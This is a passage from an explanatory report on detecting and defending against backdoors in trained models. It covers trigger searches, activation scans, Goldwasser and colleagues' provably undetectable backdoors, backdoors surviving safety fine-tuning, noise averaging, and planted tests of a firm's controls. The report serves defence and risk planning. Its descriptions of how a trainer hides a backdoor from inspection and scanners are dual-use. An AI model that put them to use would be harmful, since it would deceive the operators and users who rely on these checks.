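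Gradients can narrow the search by suggesting which token to swap next. This works best if nearly correct triggers have some effect, but in the backdoor that Souly and colleagues studied in 2025, that effect soon faded. The searcher also has to know what bad behaviour to look for. Gibberish is easy to measure, but a command that an agent issues on one try in 50 is harder to detect.

A tester who tried only odd-looking strings would also miss the input-length trigger in *MetaBackdoor* (2026) and the ordinary file paths that Hu and colleagues (2026) used as triggers.

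The other type of scan examines activations, the numbers that a model's units produce while it processes an input. A tester can record them for inputs with and without a known bad behaviour, find the direction in which the two groups differ, and check new inputs against it:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Here each h is the output of one unit, and each w measures how strongly that unit distinguishes the groups. A high score on an ordinary request is a warning. This method can work without the trigger, but the tester needs examples that resemble the hidden behaviour closely enough to give useful weights.

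Activations can also help find poisoned examples in the training set. The tester runs every example through the model and looks for the direction in which the activations vary most. Poisoned examples that share a trigger often lie together at one end of that direction. This method cannot find examples that altered code created during the training run and never saved, because they are not in the stored dataset.

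Recent attacks, including the compiler backdoor of 2025 and Microsoft's Lazarus demonstration of 2026, have passed detectors or safety tests. Lazarus edits a model's saved parameters. If the firm hashed those parameters before the edit, checking the hash could reveal the change more reliably than a scan.

A scan result is also hard to interpret without an estimate of how common backdoors are. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 90 percent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1 percent of clean ones. Among 10,000 models, it would flag about nine backdoored models and 100 clean ones, so only about 8 percent of alarms would be real. An alarm should therefore lead to a closer look at the data and code before anyone discards the model.

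### Backdoors that no test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for some models, no scanner, however good, can find every backdoor in a reasonable amount of time if certain cryptographic assumptions hold.

In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The firm hides a backdoor in the model and then sells applicants a secret adjustment, such as a change in the last digits of the amount requested, that gets any loan approved. The paper gives two ways to build such a backdoor.

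In one attack, the trainer adds a digital signature check to the model. A digital signature is a code made from a message with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The altered model treats part of each input as the message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the trainer wants. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the original model.

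The proof works for any training procedure. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which most of cryptography also requires. Under that assumption, a tester who can only send inputs to the model can't feasibly find a single input on which it differs from the clean model. Seeing other people's adjusted applications doesn't help the tester make a new one either. But the construction isn't designed to hide the signature check, so somebody who inspects the model's structure might notice it.

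The other construction hides from inspection too. It applies to a simple network whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes:

answer = sign of Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Training sets only the weights wᵢ. The trainer uses the agreed data and algorithm, and tampers only with the random numbers gᵢ. He draws them from a distribution that looks random but contains a hidden pattern. When he adds his secret key to an input, every cosine changes sign, just as moving an angle from 60 to 240 degrees changes its cosine from 0.5 to −0.5. The sum therefore changes sign too, which turns a refusal into an approval.

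Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient test can tell this network from a clean one, even given all the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that it is hard to solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on similar problems for codes meant to resist quantum computers. A version for networks with a different type of unit assumes instead that finding a hidden cluster in a random graph is hard.

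This backdoor has a weakness that the signature version lacks. Anyone who sees one input before and after the adjustment can subtract one from the other to obtain the key, then use it on every other input.

The result about inspection doesn't extend to the example firm's model, which trains all its layers. The paper describes the result as a proof of concept and leaves open whether such a backdoor could survive ordinary training. The signature backdoor is more durable. The paper proves that a trainer can rebuild any network, at a similar size and with one more layer, so that further gradient descent doesn't change it, and most natural versions of the signature check already have this property. A customer's safety fine-tuning may therefore leave the backdoor intact.

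These constructions need control of the model or of the random numbers, and an attacker who can only inject data has neither. The paper suggests that data poisoning is a poor way to get the same guarantee, because poisoned examples tend to leave traces in the activations. So the theorem is a reason to spend more on protecting the training program, where inspection afterwards may be hopeless, but not a reason to stop scanning for poisoned data.

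A replay also has to check where the random numbers came from. A checker could repeat every step of the second construction, find no error and still accept a backdoored model, because the false random numbers are in the log. Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies: the checker supplies the random numbers, the trainer proves that he drew them properly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together. The example firm could have two employees each choose a secret number, exchange hashes of the numbers and then reveal them. The firm would combine the numbers into a seed that neither employee could control. It would also have to check the code that turns the seed into starting parameters.

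### Cancelling a backdoor without finding it

An owner can sometimes make a backdoor useless without knowing whether it exists. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that runs the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averages the answers. If the adjustment that triggers the backdoor is much smaller than the noise, the averaged model treats the original and adjusted inputs almost alike. The method makes no assumption about the model, but the averaged answers stay accurate only if the correct answer does not change abruptly between similar inputs. More noise cancels larger adjustments but makes the model less accurate. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can use a larger adjustment.

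If the correct answers follow a known rule, the owner can do better. Suppose a model should compute 3x, and an attacker has made it wrong on 1 percent of inputs, including x = 7. The owner picks a random number from a wide range, say 52, runs the model on 59 and 52, and subtracts the outputs. This gives 177 − 156 = 21, the correct answer for 7, without running the model on 7. Each of the two inputs has about a 1 percent chance of being bad, so one attempt fails at most about 2 percent of the time. Taking the majority answer from three attempts lowers the failure rate to about 0.1 percent.

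Neither method suits the example firm's model. No known rule gives the right answer to an open question, and adding random noise to a sentence means changing its words, which can change what the user asked. Rewording each request before the model reads it might disrupt a trigger that depends on exact wording, but it wouldn't disrupt a company's name in a file path, because the agent needs the path intact to do its job.

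### Testing the controls

The firm can test a control by planting harmless attacks and counting how many get through. To test the reviewers, it could mix 30 fluent examples with a repeated odd phrase into the contractors' work, under several names, and keep a list so it can remove them all before training. If the reviewers find 18, they miss about 40 percent. Even if they find all 30, their true miss rate could be as high as 10 percent, because a team that misses one in ten would find all 30 about 4 percent of the time.

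The same approach works for the program. A manager could ask an engineer to submit a change that slightly alters the loss and see whether the second person approves it. Someone could replace a library on a test machine with a different file under the same version number and check that the installer refuses it. To test the replay, the firm could alter the loss for 1,000 steps of a small trial run, then reduce the alteration until the replay no longer detects it. This shows how small an attack must be to escape detection at the chosen tolerance.

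Testing a scanner requires a model that has a backdoor. The smallest model in the 250-document experiment had 600 million parameters and was trained on 12 billion tokens. By the same rule of thumb as before, training a model that size takes about 30 processor-hours and costs about $60, so the firm could afford several, each with a different trigger and behaviour. The people who run the scanner shouldn't know the triggers or which models are clean.

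### What the example firm should buy first

The firm should start with controls that take little work and stop several attackers at once. It should then add controls against the most likely sources of a backdoor, which are its contractors and its own employees. The working times below are estimates based on judgment.

| Order | Control | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two-person approval, pinned packages, a week's wait for new versions, no internet access during training | Two or three weeks of an engineer's time |
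| 2 | Author's name on every fine-tuning example; 25 examples read from each of 100 contractors | 83 hours at two minutes per example |
| 3 | Full replay of fine-tuning on separately built software | A few dollars, plus a day or two of setting up |
| 4 | Saved parameters, data hashes and a jointly chosen seed; replay of ten pretraining stretches | $590 and 12 terabytes of storage |
| 5 | Planted tests of the reviewers, the installer and the replay | About a week, repeated each year |
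| 6 | Better filters for web text | Open-ended |
| 7 | Scans of the finished model | Several days, and $60 for each practice model |

Fine-tuning comes before pretraining in the table because no later training weakens poison or altered code introduced at that stage, and because checking fine-tuning costs almost nothing. Web filters come late because a stranger's poison already has to survive the ordinary filters and the fine-tuning. If the firm starts training on its users' ratings, it should move data filtering up to second. If the firm turns the model into an agent that runs commands, a backdoor becomes much more valuable to an attacker, and a full replay of pretraining would be reasonable at $8,200.
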